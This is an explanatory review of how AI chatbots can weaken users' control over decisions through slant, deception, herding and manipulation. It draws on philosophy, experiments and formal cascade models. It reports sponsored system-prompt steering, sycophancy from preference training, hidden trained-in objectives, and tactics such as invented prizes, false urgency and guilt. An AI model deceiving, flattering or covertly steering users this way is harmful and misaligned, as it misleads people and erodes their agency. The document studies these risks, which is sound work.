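# How AI systems can steer people's decisions through bias, herding and deception

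## What control over one's decisions means, and how AI systems can weaken it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions, draft letters, compare products and give advice in ordinary language. In their research review for the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that hundreds of millions of people now come across AI-generated content every day. Much of its influence on them is harmless or useful, but some can change what they believe or buy in ways they do not notice and might not accept if they did.

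An online bookshop that earns more on certain titles could give its chatbot written instructions, hidden from customers, to favour those titles when someone asks for ideas for a new novel. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) staged this situation with real readers and catalogued the techniques in the chatbots' answers.

The customer could lose agency, meaning control over their own beliefs and decisions. They still make the final choice, but the chatbot's answer can weaken their control through slant, deception or herding. Slant is a consistent lean in an AI system's output towards one option or view, whether or not anyone intended it. If the favoured novel gets a warm paragraph while its rival gets half a line and a warning about the slow pace, the comparison is slanted even when every word is true. An example of deception is crediting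 the favoured book with a prize it never won, which leaves the customer reasoning well from a false premise. Herding happens when people adopt a view because others hold it, or because someone claims that others do. "Everyone is reading this" gives the customer some reason to choose the book, since popular books are often good, but it replaces the customer's own judgement with that of a crowd that may not exist.

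People's opinions and choices can also converge without anyone knowing what others think or choose. If thousands of people consult the same chatbot and its answers all lean the same way, their choices become more alike. This is common-source convergence, and it can also happen when people use different chatbots that lean the same way.

Bengio and colleagues use the word "autonomy" for roughly what agency means above. They divide it into authenticity, which is having values and motives that are one's own rather than the product of manipulation or deception, and agency in a narrower sense, which is the opportunity, ability and freedom to act on one's choices. The damage to the bookshop customer is almost entirely to authenticity, which is partly why it is hard to see from outside.

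In April 2019, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. In discussing human agency, the group warned that AI systems can shape behaviour through mechanisms that are hard to detect, and it named "unfair manipulation, deception, herding and conditioning" as possible threats to individual autonomy. It defined none of the four terms. Conditioning means building a habit through repeated reward, as a phone game does when it gives out coins for each daily visit. Slant belongs on the list too, because an AI system's answers can lean one way without anyone intending it, which leaves the person who relies on them no better off than if the slant were deliberate.

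The guidelines were voluntary, but they are still in use. The European Commission's experts made them into a self-assessment checklist in July 2020, and legislators cited them in the preamble to the EU AI Act. In *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) train engineers and ethics reviewers on the group's seven requirements, the first of which is "human agency and oversight". They split that requirement in two, which makes sense because a company can control its AI system while the system weakens users' control over their own decisions.

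### The words for influence

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does, such as an advertisement or a friend's praise for a film. The narrower terms below largely follow *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities.

Rational persuasion uses honest reasons and evidence that the person can weigh. For example, a pharmacist might point out that the cheaper pill contains the same active ingredient. Rational persuasion can still lead to harm. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who follows sound advice to cook a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

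Manipulation is influence that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) lists everyday tactics, including guilt trips, constant nagging, and making someone doubt their own judgement so that they will rely on yours.

Deception between people means deliberately causing a false belief, as a seller does by winding back a car's mileage counter. It is unclear whether a program can intend anything, so El-Sayed and colleagues adopt a definition that avoids the question, under which an AI system deceives when its output systematically causes false beliefs that serve some goal. A run of inflated ratings, all for sponsored books, would meet this definition, but one wrong date in an answer about history would not.

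Coercion leaves a person no real choice, usually through a threat too serious to resist, as when a mugger demands a wallet. Nudging changes how options are arranged but leaves all of them open, as when a cafeteria manager puts fruit at eye level and cake on a lower shelf. Sycophancy refers specifically to an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, as when it offers only praise for a business plan with an obvious flaw.

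Scholars disagree about where manipulation begins. Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, describes the usual scheme in medical ethics, which counts everything between rational persuasion and coercion as manipulation. Under that scheme, the cafeteria manager would be manipulating people. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, says philosophers still lack a broad theory of manipulation. In practice, people also mix manipulation with rational persuasion. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, a fitness coach cites good evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session.

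### How a chatbot is made, and where a slant gets in

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that produces text one fragment at a time. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of writing. It predicts each next fragment, and they adjust its internal settings according to how far off the prediction was. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it is not yet much use as an assistant. Developers make it useful mainly through preference training. In a common version, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers train a second model to imitate these judgments, then adjust the chatbot towards answers that the second model scores highly. Finally, a company gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally do not see. A bank and a bookshop can rent the same model and use different system prompts to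 offer quite different assistants.

A slant can enter at each of these stages. If the collected writing covers one country's politics or one brand's products more fully or favorably than another's, the answers may lean the same way, even if nobody intended it. Outsiders can also plant material in the training text or in web pages that the chatbot looks up while it answers.

People who cannot check a claim may still rate an answer highly because it pleases them, so preference training unintentionally strengthens a model's tendency to agree with users along with its helpfulness. Bengio and colleagues warn that this training may even reward a model for manipulating its users. They add that training for truthfulness may not solve the problem, because it can reward falsehoods that are harder to detect.

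The owner of a model can influence its answers more directly. The owner decides what the raters should reward, and the owner or an intruder could try to train in a hidden objective, a goal that steers the model's answers without appearing in any instruction. Researchers have done this with simple objectives, according to Bengio and colleagues, but no one has established how feasible it would be with a product on the market.

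The system prompt is the easiest place to introduce a slant, because it takes only a few sentences and no retraining. An advertiser need only pay the company that writes it. The bookshop's slant came from instructions in the system prompt. When Salvi and colleagues listed the sponsored books first but didn't tell the models to promote them, the models described those books much as they described the others, so the lopsided descriptions came from the instruction to promote. Customers see only the finished answer, which rarely reveals whether it has been slanted. Salvi and colleagues point out that an outside auditor can't tell much more without access to the instructions and the company's logs.

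### Reading the size of an effect

Experiments on influence mostly report their results in percentage points or in standard deviations.

A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. In the book experiment, 22.4% of the people who used an ordinary search page chose a sponsored title, compared with 61.2% of those whose chatbot was instructed to promote sponsored titles. The gap is 38.8 percentage points. It can also be described as a 173% increase, since 61.2 is about 2.7 times 22.4, which is equally correct but sounds far more dramatic. Salvi and colleagues had marked one book in five as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored title 20% of the time, only slightly less often than those who used the search page. Measured percentages like these have a margin of error, which researchers usually give as a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range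 of true values that fit the data well. For the 61.2%, the interval runs from 56.4% to 65.9%.

Points can also measure movement along a scale. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their belief from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with a model. An average shift of 10 points might mean that everybody moved by 10, or that one person in ten moved from 0 to 100 while the other nine stayed where they were.

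Standard deviations make it possible to compare studies that used different scales. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around their average, and the effect size expresses the change as a fraction of that spread:

effect size = (average with the AI − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25. A shift of 5 points is then an effect of 0.2. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 moves a person from the middle of the comparison group to above about 58% of it, and an effect of 0.5 moves them above about 69%. Under a rule of thumb from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. These labels can mislead, because the same 5-point shift is an effect of 0.5 on a question where people mostly agree and the standard deviation is only 10, and even a small effect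 can decide a close election.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Philosophical argument, unlike measurement, can establish which forms of influence wrong a person and why, but it cannot establish how often the wrong occurs. Formal models describe people and AI systems in equations or simulations. They show what follows from stated assumptions, such as how far one source's error spreads if everyone gives that source a certain weight. Their conclusions are only as reliable as those assumptions, and researchers have to measure how much weight people actually give a chatbot.

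Akbulut and colleagues distinguish a model's propensity for manipulation from its efficacy. Propensity is how often the model uses manipulative tactics. Researchers can measure it without involving the public by giving the model a large set of prepared prompts and counting the tactics in its replies. Efficacy is how much the model's output changes what people believe or do, so measuring it requires human participants. In nine experiments with 10,101 participants, the researchers found that propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. A test of tactics alone therefore cannot establish whether a model has much or little influence.

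Experiments on people give the best evidence of cause because researchers randomly assign participants to different versions of the chatbot, so the groups should otherwise be alike. But these experiments are also artificial. Participants are typically paid volunteers who attend a single session, and the stakes must stay low because, as Akbulut and colleagues note, it would be unethical to inflict real harm in order to measure it.

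Records of real conversations show what happens outside the laboratory, but AI companies hold most of them and give outsiders limited access. The records also tend not to establish cause. Bengio and colleagues cite studies suggesting that people with existing mental health difficulties use chatbots more heavily, so a link between heavy use and distress could run in either direction, or both. Reports of single incidents prove that something can happen, and occasionally reveal a harm that nobody had thought to test for, but they don't show how often it happens because uneventful conversations go unreported.

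Where there are few data, researchers have to rely on expert judgement. In March 2026 thirty specialists met in Valencia for three days to map the risks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on the meeting, includes manipulation and sycophancy among the behaviours that should count as a breach, alongside ordinary security failures. Such meetings show fairly well what informed people worry about, but they are weak evidence of how common the problem is, particularly because specialists who read the same papers are likely to overlook the same things.

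## Arguments about when influence becomes manipulation

Whether an AI system manipulates someone depends partly on what manipulation is, and philosophers have proposed several definitions. Four cases show where the definitions part ways:

- When a resident asks about a planned bypass, a chatbot gives only true facts, but picks the ones that favour building it.
- A model recommends one brand of laptop more often than the evidence warrants, although nobody at the company that built it intended this.
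- A health chatbot makes a smoker feel guilty about his children so that he will give up.
- A woman with two job offers asks a chatbot to tell her which one to take.

### The main accounts

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. An influence is hidden if the person is unaware of it, or if it violates assumptions that people can normally rely on. Smokers who see a graphic warning on a cigarette packet know roughly why it is there, so its influence is not hidden, even if they know nothing about the psychology of disgust. But if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to print the warnings so that smokers would turn to drink, the same picture would be a hidden influence.

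Hidden influence does not always lead to a worse decision. Suppose a man who wants to drink less comes across articles about the calories in alcohol, unaware that his friends posted them for him to find. On Susser and colleagues' account, his friends have manipulated him, even though he approves of the choice he makes. If they had openly waved martinis at him, they would only have tempted him, because he could have seen what they were doing and taken it into account. Susser and colleagues also require that someone intends the influence to stay hidden.

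In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain standards. By these standards, beliefs should be true, emotions should fit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice. Iago manipulates Othello, for example, by filling him with groundless jealousy. Noggle uses the manipulator's own view of the standards, so someone who sincerely passes on a false rumour is not manipulating anyone.

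Noggle's account fits trickery better than pressure. A teenager who nags for a phone until a parent gives in has not obviously given the parent a false belief or a misplaced emotion. Noggle's 2025 version therefore defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, and counts giving in against one's better judgement as a mistake, according to the revised Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. The entry leaves open whether pressure works by inducing such a mistake.

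Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that much manipulation is not hidden. In one of his examples, an expert in targeted advertising sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why they appear, yet she begins to doubt her plan not to have children. Klenk also objects that the hidden-influence account makes manipulation depend on whether the target notices it. If a car buyer sees through a salesman's flattery, the account implies that the salesman did not manipulate him. Susser and colleagues can partly answer this, because they also condemn "manipulative practices", meaning methods that a reasonable person should expect to manipulate people, whether or not they succeed.

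By Klenk's own definition, a manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether the method reveals to that person any reasons they may have for it. A meditation app's reminder is manipulative if the designers would have sent it whether or not it showed users a reason to meditate, for instance because it keeps people using the app. This definition covers much of ordinary selling and much of what parents do with small children. Klenk accepts this because, on his account, manipulative influence is not necessarily wrong.

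In earlier work, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection. Susser and colleagues object that "sufficiently" brings in a value judgement about how much engagement people are owed. According to the Stanford entry, Sunstein doubts in a 2025 book that any precise definition can capture the everyday concept. He proposes a legal right against certain forms of manipulation, for which an approximate definition will do. However, an approximate definition does not settle whether a given chatbot's answer wronged the person who received it.

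### The accounts applied to the four cases

The table applies the three definitions to cases that their authors mostly did not discuss.

| Case | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Faulty mental state (Noggle) | Carelessness about reasons (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True facts that favour one side | Manipulation if someone conceals the selection | Manipulation if the aim is a lopsided view | Manipulation if only the effect guided the selection |
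| A slant nobody intended | Not manipulation | Not manipulation in the 1996 version | Not manipulation unless someone aims at the result |
| Guilt to stop someone smoking | Not manipulation if the smoker can see it | Manipulation if the guilt is excessive or misplaced | Manipulation if the designers cared only that guilt works |
| A request to be told what to do | Not manipulation unless the adviser has a concealed aim | Not manipulation unless the answer feigns confidence | Possibly manipulation if the answer gives no reasons |

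In the bypass case, checking the chatbot's sentences one by one would reveal nothing wrong. The resident hears about shorter journeys and fewer accidents but not about the lost woodland, and she reasons well from what she has. Sunstein's earlier definition does not fit this case well, because every sentence appeals to her judgement. The philosopher Massimo Renzo, quoted in the Stanford entry, offers a better description. He holds that manipulators make people's own ability to respond to reasons serve the manipulators' ends. The more carefully the resident reasons from the facts she was given, the more reliably she reaches the intended conclusion. If the chatbot had said it was arguing for the bypass, as a barrister argues for a client, she could have allowed for that.

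The laptop slant falls outside all three definitions because nobody intends it. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, stresses that Noggle's account, the most influential of its kind, ties manipulation to an agent who intentionally influences someone. That changes the verdict if the company discovers the slant and quietly leaves it in because sales have risen. Yet the buyer gets the same lopsided advice before and after the discovery. A definition based on intent helps assign blame but is a poor guide to how much control the buyer has lost.

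In the smoker's case, much depends on how the chatbot uses guilt. Susser and colleagues hold that people who know someone is working on their guilt either can resist, and so still make their own decision, or cannot, and so are coerced. They would judge a subtler chatbot differently if it remembered that the smoker had missed his daughter's school play and casually brought this up whenever he wavered, using unrelated guilt to wear him down. Noggle would consider whether the guilt is appropriate, as some may be for a father who smokes beside an asthmatic child. Klenk would consider how the designers chose guilt. In his view, if they tried several methods and kept whichever got the most smokers to quit, they manipulated even those who had excellent reasons to quit.

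The woman with two job offers knows that she is getting a recommendation, because she asked for one. Under Klenk's definition, a bare "take the second job" might still count as manipulation because it reveals none of her reasons for taking it, which is an odd result when it is exactly what she wanted. A reliable adviser's recommendation does seem to be a reason in itself, but that only helps her if the chatbot is reliable about jobs and she can tell that it is.

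### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate or deceive

Developers can produce a manipulative system without meaning to. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways this can happen. A model may imitate the manipulation in human writing, or a system trained to maximise approval, clicks or viewing time may learn to manipulate people because this raises its score. For example, a video service might draw viewers into a long series that they finish mainly because they have already spent many hours on it.

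Carroll and colleagues analyse manipulation by AI systems along four dimensions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. A causal diagram, with arrows running from the system's actions to its reward, can reveal this incentive. If a path passes through the user's state of mind, the system can raise its reward by changing the user's mind. An incentive does not prove manipulation, since the system may never learn to exploit it. Manipulative behaviour could also arise by chance, without an incentive.

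To distinguish chance from a pattern, one proposal defines intent by what a system does, without claiming that it is conscious. A system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. The proposal suggests checking whether the system adapts to keep its influence. If a sales chatbot flatters a customer, then switches to false urgency and then guilt when that fails, always towards the same purchase, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. Stricter tests, such as whether the system foresaw the result, are harder to apply because they require knowing what the model expects to happen, and a language model does not store its expectations in a form that researchers can simply read.

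Later writers have applied this approach to law. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, use the definition of intent to separate systems that manipulate incidentally from those that do so purposefully. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) offers two ways to avoid having to establish the machine's state of mind. The law could consider the designer's intention instead, or foreseeable harm could replace intention, as it does in negligence law. The second option suits the laptop company better, since it did not intend a slant but could have tested for one. Both are harder to apply when a system behaves in ways its designer did not plan.

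It is also unclear whether manipulation between people requires conscious intent. In an example from the philosopher Kate Manne, retold in the Stanford entry, a woman named Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, though she does not consciously intend this. If Joan manipulates her relatives, then manipulation does not require a conscious plan. The example supports only part of the case that machines can manipulate, because Joan plausibly has a motive that she hides from herself, and it is disputed whether a language model has any such motive. Some philosophers therefore prefer to say that machines exert "manipulation-like" influence.

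Klenk suggested in 2021 that machines might be unable to influence people without manipulating them, because most machines could not grasp causes, let alone reasons. That argument is weaker now that language models can fluently set out reasons for and against a choice. But it remains unclear whether a model gives those reasons because they would help the user see what matters, or because such answers scored well in training.

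Deception raises less difficulty, because the definition that El-Sayed and colleagues adopt does not require intent. Their definition of manipulation doesn't depend on what the system or its maker intended either. They call output manipulative if it is likely to shape what people believe, prefer or do, works by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade the person's decision-making. The slanted laptop recommendations could meet this definition if they misrepresent how good the laptops are, which makes it more useful for protecting buyers than definitions that require intent.

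### The argument that AI steering weakens agency

The case against steering does not depend on deciding who counts as a manipulator. It draws mainly on Susser and colleagues, who speak of autonomy, and it can take the following form:

1. People control a decision when they make it for reasons that they could recognise and endorse as their own.
2. To do that while relying on advice, they need a roughly correct idea of what shapes the advice.
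3. Slanted or deceptive AI output can change a decision while that idea is wrong.
4. Such output can therefore weaken people's control over their decisions, even if they remain free to choose any option and choose well.

Premise 1 requires only that people could give a rough account of their reasons if asked, not that they reflect on every step. According to the Stanford entry, the philosopher Sarah Buss objects that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that much of courtship involves benign manipulation. Defenders can answer that people given false information still make choices but are less able to reach the goals they have chosen.

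A more practical objection is that people often endorse the result afterwards. A reader may love a novel that a chatbot recommended only because a publisher paid. Susser and colleagues reply with a remark by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture even though a decorator might do it better. People value making the choice themselves as well as liking the result. This reply is convincing for careers and votes, but less so for novels. Susser and colleagues suggest that people might tolerate more outside influence as shoppers than as citizens.

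People's satisfaction with a decision is weak evidence that they weren't manipulated, because the same influence may have shaped how they judge the result. A better test would be whether they still endorse the decision once they know how the chatbot arrived at its advice. Someone who learns that the advice was sponsored and doesn't mind has lost little.

One objection to premise 2 is that all information is selected. A surgeon has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, and a chatbot that compares laptops has to begin with one of them. If no answer is neutral, there seems to be no baseline for calling one slanted. The Stanford entry replies with an analogy. Jones cannot avoid bumping into other passengers in a crowded subway car, but that does not entitle him to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes. Likewise, the fact that some influence is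 unavoidable does not excuse anyone who exploits it.

The story is less helpful for judging an unintended slant, which resembles the ordinary jostling. But premise 2 compares the advice with what the user reasonably takes it to be, which doesn't require a perfectly neutral answer. The laptop buyer assumes that the ranking reflects quality and price. If it instead reflects which brand's reviews were most common in the training text, that assumption is false, regardless of who is to blame.

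The objection to premise 3 is that people may hand over a decision on purpose, which is itself an exercise of agency. A busy parent who lets a chatbot plan the week's meals has decided what deserves attention. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) reserve "delegation" for a strong form of reliance, in which someone bases a consequential decision on an AI system's answer with little checking, comparison or thought. They argue that delegation to doctors or lawyers is partial, open to challenge and backed by professional responsibility, while delegation to a chatbot may be total, with opaque reasoning and no one to hold to account. They also acknowledge that AI advice can help people who cannot afford a professional, and that nobody yet knows how common such strong reliance on AI is.

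The contrast between chatbots and human advisers is less sharp than some argue, since a chatbot can lay out several options and some financial advisers earn commission. It matters more whether people chose to hand over this particular decision, whether they can take it back, and whether the adviser serves the aims they think it serves. A bookshop customer who says "just pick me something good" has authorised the chatbot to choose on their behalf, but not on a publisher's. Delegating a decision can therefore justify relying on an adviser without excusing hidden bias in the advice. Freely delegating many decisions might also gradually leave people less able to decide for themselves. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno find almost no systematic research on this.

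Few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong on balance. For example, an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is seems justified. A common view is that manipulation is wrong in itself to some degree, but that other considerations can outweigh the wrong. The Stanford entry gives the case of a man who manipulates a woman out of going back to an abusive partner. He may well be right to do it, but an honest way would still have been better.

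Shlomo Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is typically bad, though he counts as manipulation much of the tact that smooths over awkward moments. On the common view, the chatbot might be justified in using guilt on the smoker as a last resort, after it has tried honest reasons. Someone also has to judge whether the outcome is good, and a company that profits from it is badly placed to do so.

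### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm that the debate over good outcomes tends to treat as one. Process harm is damage to the way a person decides, and outcome harm is what follows from the decision, such as lost money or a worse illness. Either can occur without the other. A chatbot that invents a deadline to get someone into a good pension scheme harms the process but improves the outcome, while honest advice can lead to a bad outcome without harming the process, as in the allergy example. El-Sayed and colleagues focus on process harm because earlier protections had mostly dealt with outcomes.

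Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always involves process harm, and that outcome harm follows only if the attempt succeeds and the change goes against the person's interests. But if a saver ignores the chatbot's invented deadline, it is hard to say how their decision-making was harmed. "Manipulative practice" describes this case better, because the chatbot's method was wrong, and dangerous if many people encounter it, even though it did not harm this saver.

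Neither process harm nor outcome harm is easy to measure directly, so Akbulut and colleagues use a model's propensity as a stand-in for the first and its efficacy for the second. A count of tactics can easily miss the bypass chatbot, because each of its sentences is unobjectionable on its own. Sound arguments can change beliefs as well as tricks can, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call what they measure "persuasive efficacy". A slant can also keep people from changing their minds. If a resident already favours the bypass, and would have changed her mind on hearing about the woodland, her belief does not move and the measured effect is zero.

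*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards a hidden objective, but it measures shifts in belief to evaluate an interface that discloses manipulation to users. These shifts are a reasonable test of whether the interface reduces the influence, but on their own they cannot show whether the influence was covert. Asking participants does not solve the problem, because Carroll and colleagues note that people may be mistaken about how a system works and that the question itself can prompt them to say yes. Franklin and colleagues add that covertness is an imperfect proxy for manipulation, since guilt trips can manipulate people openly.

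Measuring influence also requires a baseline. If researchers compare people with their earlier selves, every change looks like harm, even though people who read the news should change some of their beliefs. Carroll and colleagues discuss estimating how people would have changed without the system, which is the right comparison but much harder to make.

Some harm appears only over time. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue that a warm reply, "I understand, and I am here", and a cooler one that offers the user some options can do identical harm if both are available without limit, because the harm develops over the course of the relationship. Someone who brings every difficult decision to a chatbot for a year may be harmed without ever receiving a reply that a tester would mark as manipulative.

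Outcomes still appeal to rule-makers because they are easier to establish, and the EU AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues also measure smaller effects, partly because harm that is slight for one person may be large for a society. A slant that cost each of a million laptop buyers twenty euros would barely trouble any of them, but together they would lose twenty million euros.

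## Models of how one source can move many people together

If a chatbot recommends one brand of laptop too often, more people will buy that brand. This is common-source convergence if they all asked the chatbot, and herding if they chose the laptop because others had bought it, or were said to have. Researchers cannot tell the two apart from sales figures alone. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2015) describes the same problem in financial markets, where economists had counted clusters of similar trades as herding even though investors might all have been reacting to one public announcement.

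The distinction matters for preventing convergence. A shop that hides its bestseller list makes herding harder, but its customers can still all ask the same chatbot what to buy. Economists and computer scientists have built formal models of both mechanisms, though these show only what could happen.

### Information cascades

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives an example in which a hundred people arrive one at a time at two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. They all know that, before any clues are considered, A has a 51% chance of being better. Each person also has a private clue, which may be wrong, and all the clues are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the clues favour B, but the one person whose clue favours A arrives first and chooses A. The second person works out what the first clue must have been. It cancels her own clue, which favours B, so she relies on the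 51% and also chooses A. She would have chosen A whatever her clue was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was in. Everyone eats at A, although the hundred clues together make it practically certain that B is better.

Everyone in the queue reasons well, but information gets lost because people can see each other's choices and not the clues behind them. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) call this an informational cascade in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. It begins when a person's choice no longer depends on their own information.

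In the basic model, two options, X and Y, are equally likely to be the better one. Suppose X is better and each person's clue is right 70% of the time.

1. The first person follows their clue, and so picks X with probability 0.7.
2. The second person infers the first person's clue from that choice. If their own clue agrees, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the two clues cancel and they toss a coin.
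3. If the first two people chose alike, the third copies them, even against their own clue. Say two people picked X and the third person's clue points to Y. The first choice cancels that clue. The second choice might have been a coin toss, but it is still some evidence for X, which leaves X with about a 57% chance of being better. Everyone after the third person reasons the same way.
4. If the first two people chose differently, their choices cancel and the third person starts afresh.

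The first two people both pick X with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.15) = 0.595, where 0.15 is the chance that the second clue points to Y and the coin then favours X. They both pick Y with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.35) = 0.195. In the remaining 21% of cases they split, which only restarts the process. The share of cascades that settle on the wrong option is therefore 0.195 ÷ (0.595 + 0.195), or about one in four. For clues that are right with probability p, the general formula is:

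share of wrong cascades = (1 − p)(2 − p) ÷ [2(1 − p + p²)]

Cascades also start quickly, and after ten people the chance that none has started is about 0.04%. A crowd of any size then gets the answer right 75% of the time, barely better than one person acting alone on a single clue. If a hundred people voted on their own clues without seeing each other's choices, the majority would almost always be right.

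An AI system could start a cascade even if customers never see one another choose. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that a summary of earlier choices, such as total sales, can replace the full history. In their basic model, once one option leads by two choices, everyone who follows picks it regardless of their own private clue. A chatbot that tells a customer "most people choose X" can therefore put that customer in the position of the model's third person, who has seen two people make the same choice. If the chatbot invented the claim, the cascade begins with no private clue behind it, and the purchases that follow may make the claim true. For this to happen, customers must trust the chatbot about as much as they would trust seeing the choices themselves, and later customers must learn of the purchases. If the chatbot instead repeats the claim to each customer separately, herding is combined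 with a common source, because all the customers rely on one adviser to tell them what others chose.

Cascades are easy to break, at least among people who understand them. A cascade reflects the information of about two people, however many have joined it since, so one public clue can be enough to make people use their own judgement again, even if it is weaker than any individual's own clue. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that when clues are right 75% of the time, 81% of crowds end up on the right option with no public information. An average of one public clue per thousand people raises this to 86%, and ten raise it to 98%. But a customer who hears "10,000 people bought this" and imagines 10,000 independent opinions will not change their mind over one bad review. That mistake would make real cascades harder to break than those in the model.

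It also helps if the first few people choose without seeing anyone else's choice. Banerjee shows that people who did not yet know their place in the queue might all agree to this rule, because those first choices would then reveal real information. A continuous range of actions, such as how much money to invest, can also help, because each choice can reveal more of the clue behind it. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a proof that behaviour then generally converges on the correct action.

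### One adviser with one error

Common-source convergence does not require people to decide in sequence or to know anything about one another. Suppose 10,000 residents each estimate what percentage of their town's traffic a new bypass would remove. Their errors are independent, average zero, and have a standard deviation of 20 points. Each resident then asks the same AI system, whose answer is 10 points too high, and gives that answer 30% of the weight in a revised estimate. A resident's final error is 0.7 times their original error, plus 3 points from the AI.

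The typical error of the average estimate, meaning the square root of the average squared error, is:

typical error = √[(1 − w)² × s² ÷ n + w² × b²]

Here w is the weight on the AI's answer, s is the standard deviation of people's own errors, n is the number of people, and b is the AI's error. For one resident, this gives √(14² + 3²), or about 14.3 points, down from 20. In the average of all 10,000 residents, their own errors nearly cancel out, but the 3 points from the AI remain.

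| People averaged | Typical error without the AI | Typical error with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 3.0 |

The advice makes the average estimate more accurate in groups of up to 22 people and less accurate in larger groups. Whether it does harm therefore depends on how the estimates are used. It helps residents who are each deciding whether to move house, but harms a council that averages their answers to decide whether to build the road.

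Relying heavily on the AI also makes sense for each resident individually. A resident who wanted only to minimise their own error, and knew the typical size of their error and the AI's, would give the AI 80% of the weight. That would cut their typical error to about 8.9 points, but if every resident did it, their average estimate would be 8 points too high.

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, prove a more general result about people who repeatedly average their neighbours' opinions. A large society converges on the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero as the society grows. The AI in the example fails this condition because it keeps its 30% however many people consult it.

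The calculation assumes that everyone gives the AI the same weight and receives advice with the same error. It also assumes that the crowd started out unbiased, which favours the crowd. If the residents had overestimated by 15 points on average, the same advice would have reduced the average error from 15 to 13.5, because the AI's error was smaller than theirs. A shared adviser does the most damage where the average of people's independent judgements was already accurate.

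Users who discount the advice reduce the error it adds to the average, but their own estimates improve less. At a weight of 10%, the average is off by only 1 point, while an individual's typical error is still about 18. Personalised answers would help if their errors differed from person to person, since those errors would then cancel like the residents' own. Personalising the tone or the examples would not help if every answer kept the same 10-point error.

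Using different AI systems helps to the extent that their errors are independent. If three systems each had typical errors of 10 points and a third of the residents used each one, independent errors would leave the average off by about 1.7 points instead of 3. But Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three language models from different companies. At that correlation, the average would still be off by about 2.8 points. The figure may overstate how similar the systems' errors would be on a task like the residents'. Spiro measured each error against the same yes-or-no outcome, and a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

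### Algorithmic monoculture

A shared adviser can do harm even if it is unbiased and more accurate than the people it replaces, if those people are competing for the same things. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) study two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the evaluators make independent mistakes. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

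Whichever firm goes first does better with the algorithm. If both use it, the second firm has to take the algorithm's second choice instead of getting a fresh opinion from its own evaluator. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee with two posts to fill. It could hire the top two people on its list, or hire the top one and meet again the next day to draw up a new list from scratch for the other post. Under several standard assumptions about how rankings go wrong, meeting again gives the better result on average.

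Their main theorem requires both this preference for a fresh ranking and a preference for a weaker rival, since a less accurate competitor is more likely to leave a good candidate behind. Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better by using, whatever the other does. Yet the two firms would hire better people overall if both relied on humans.

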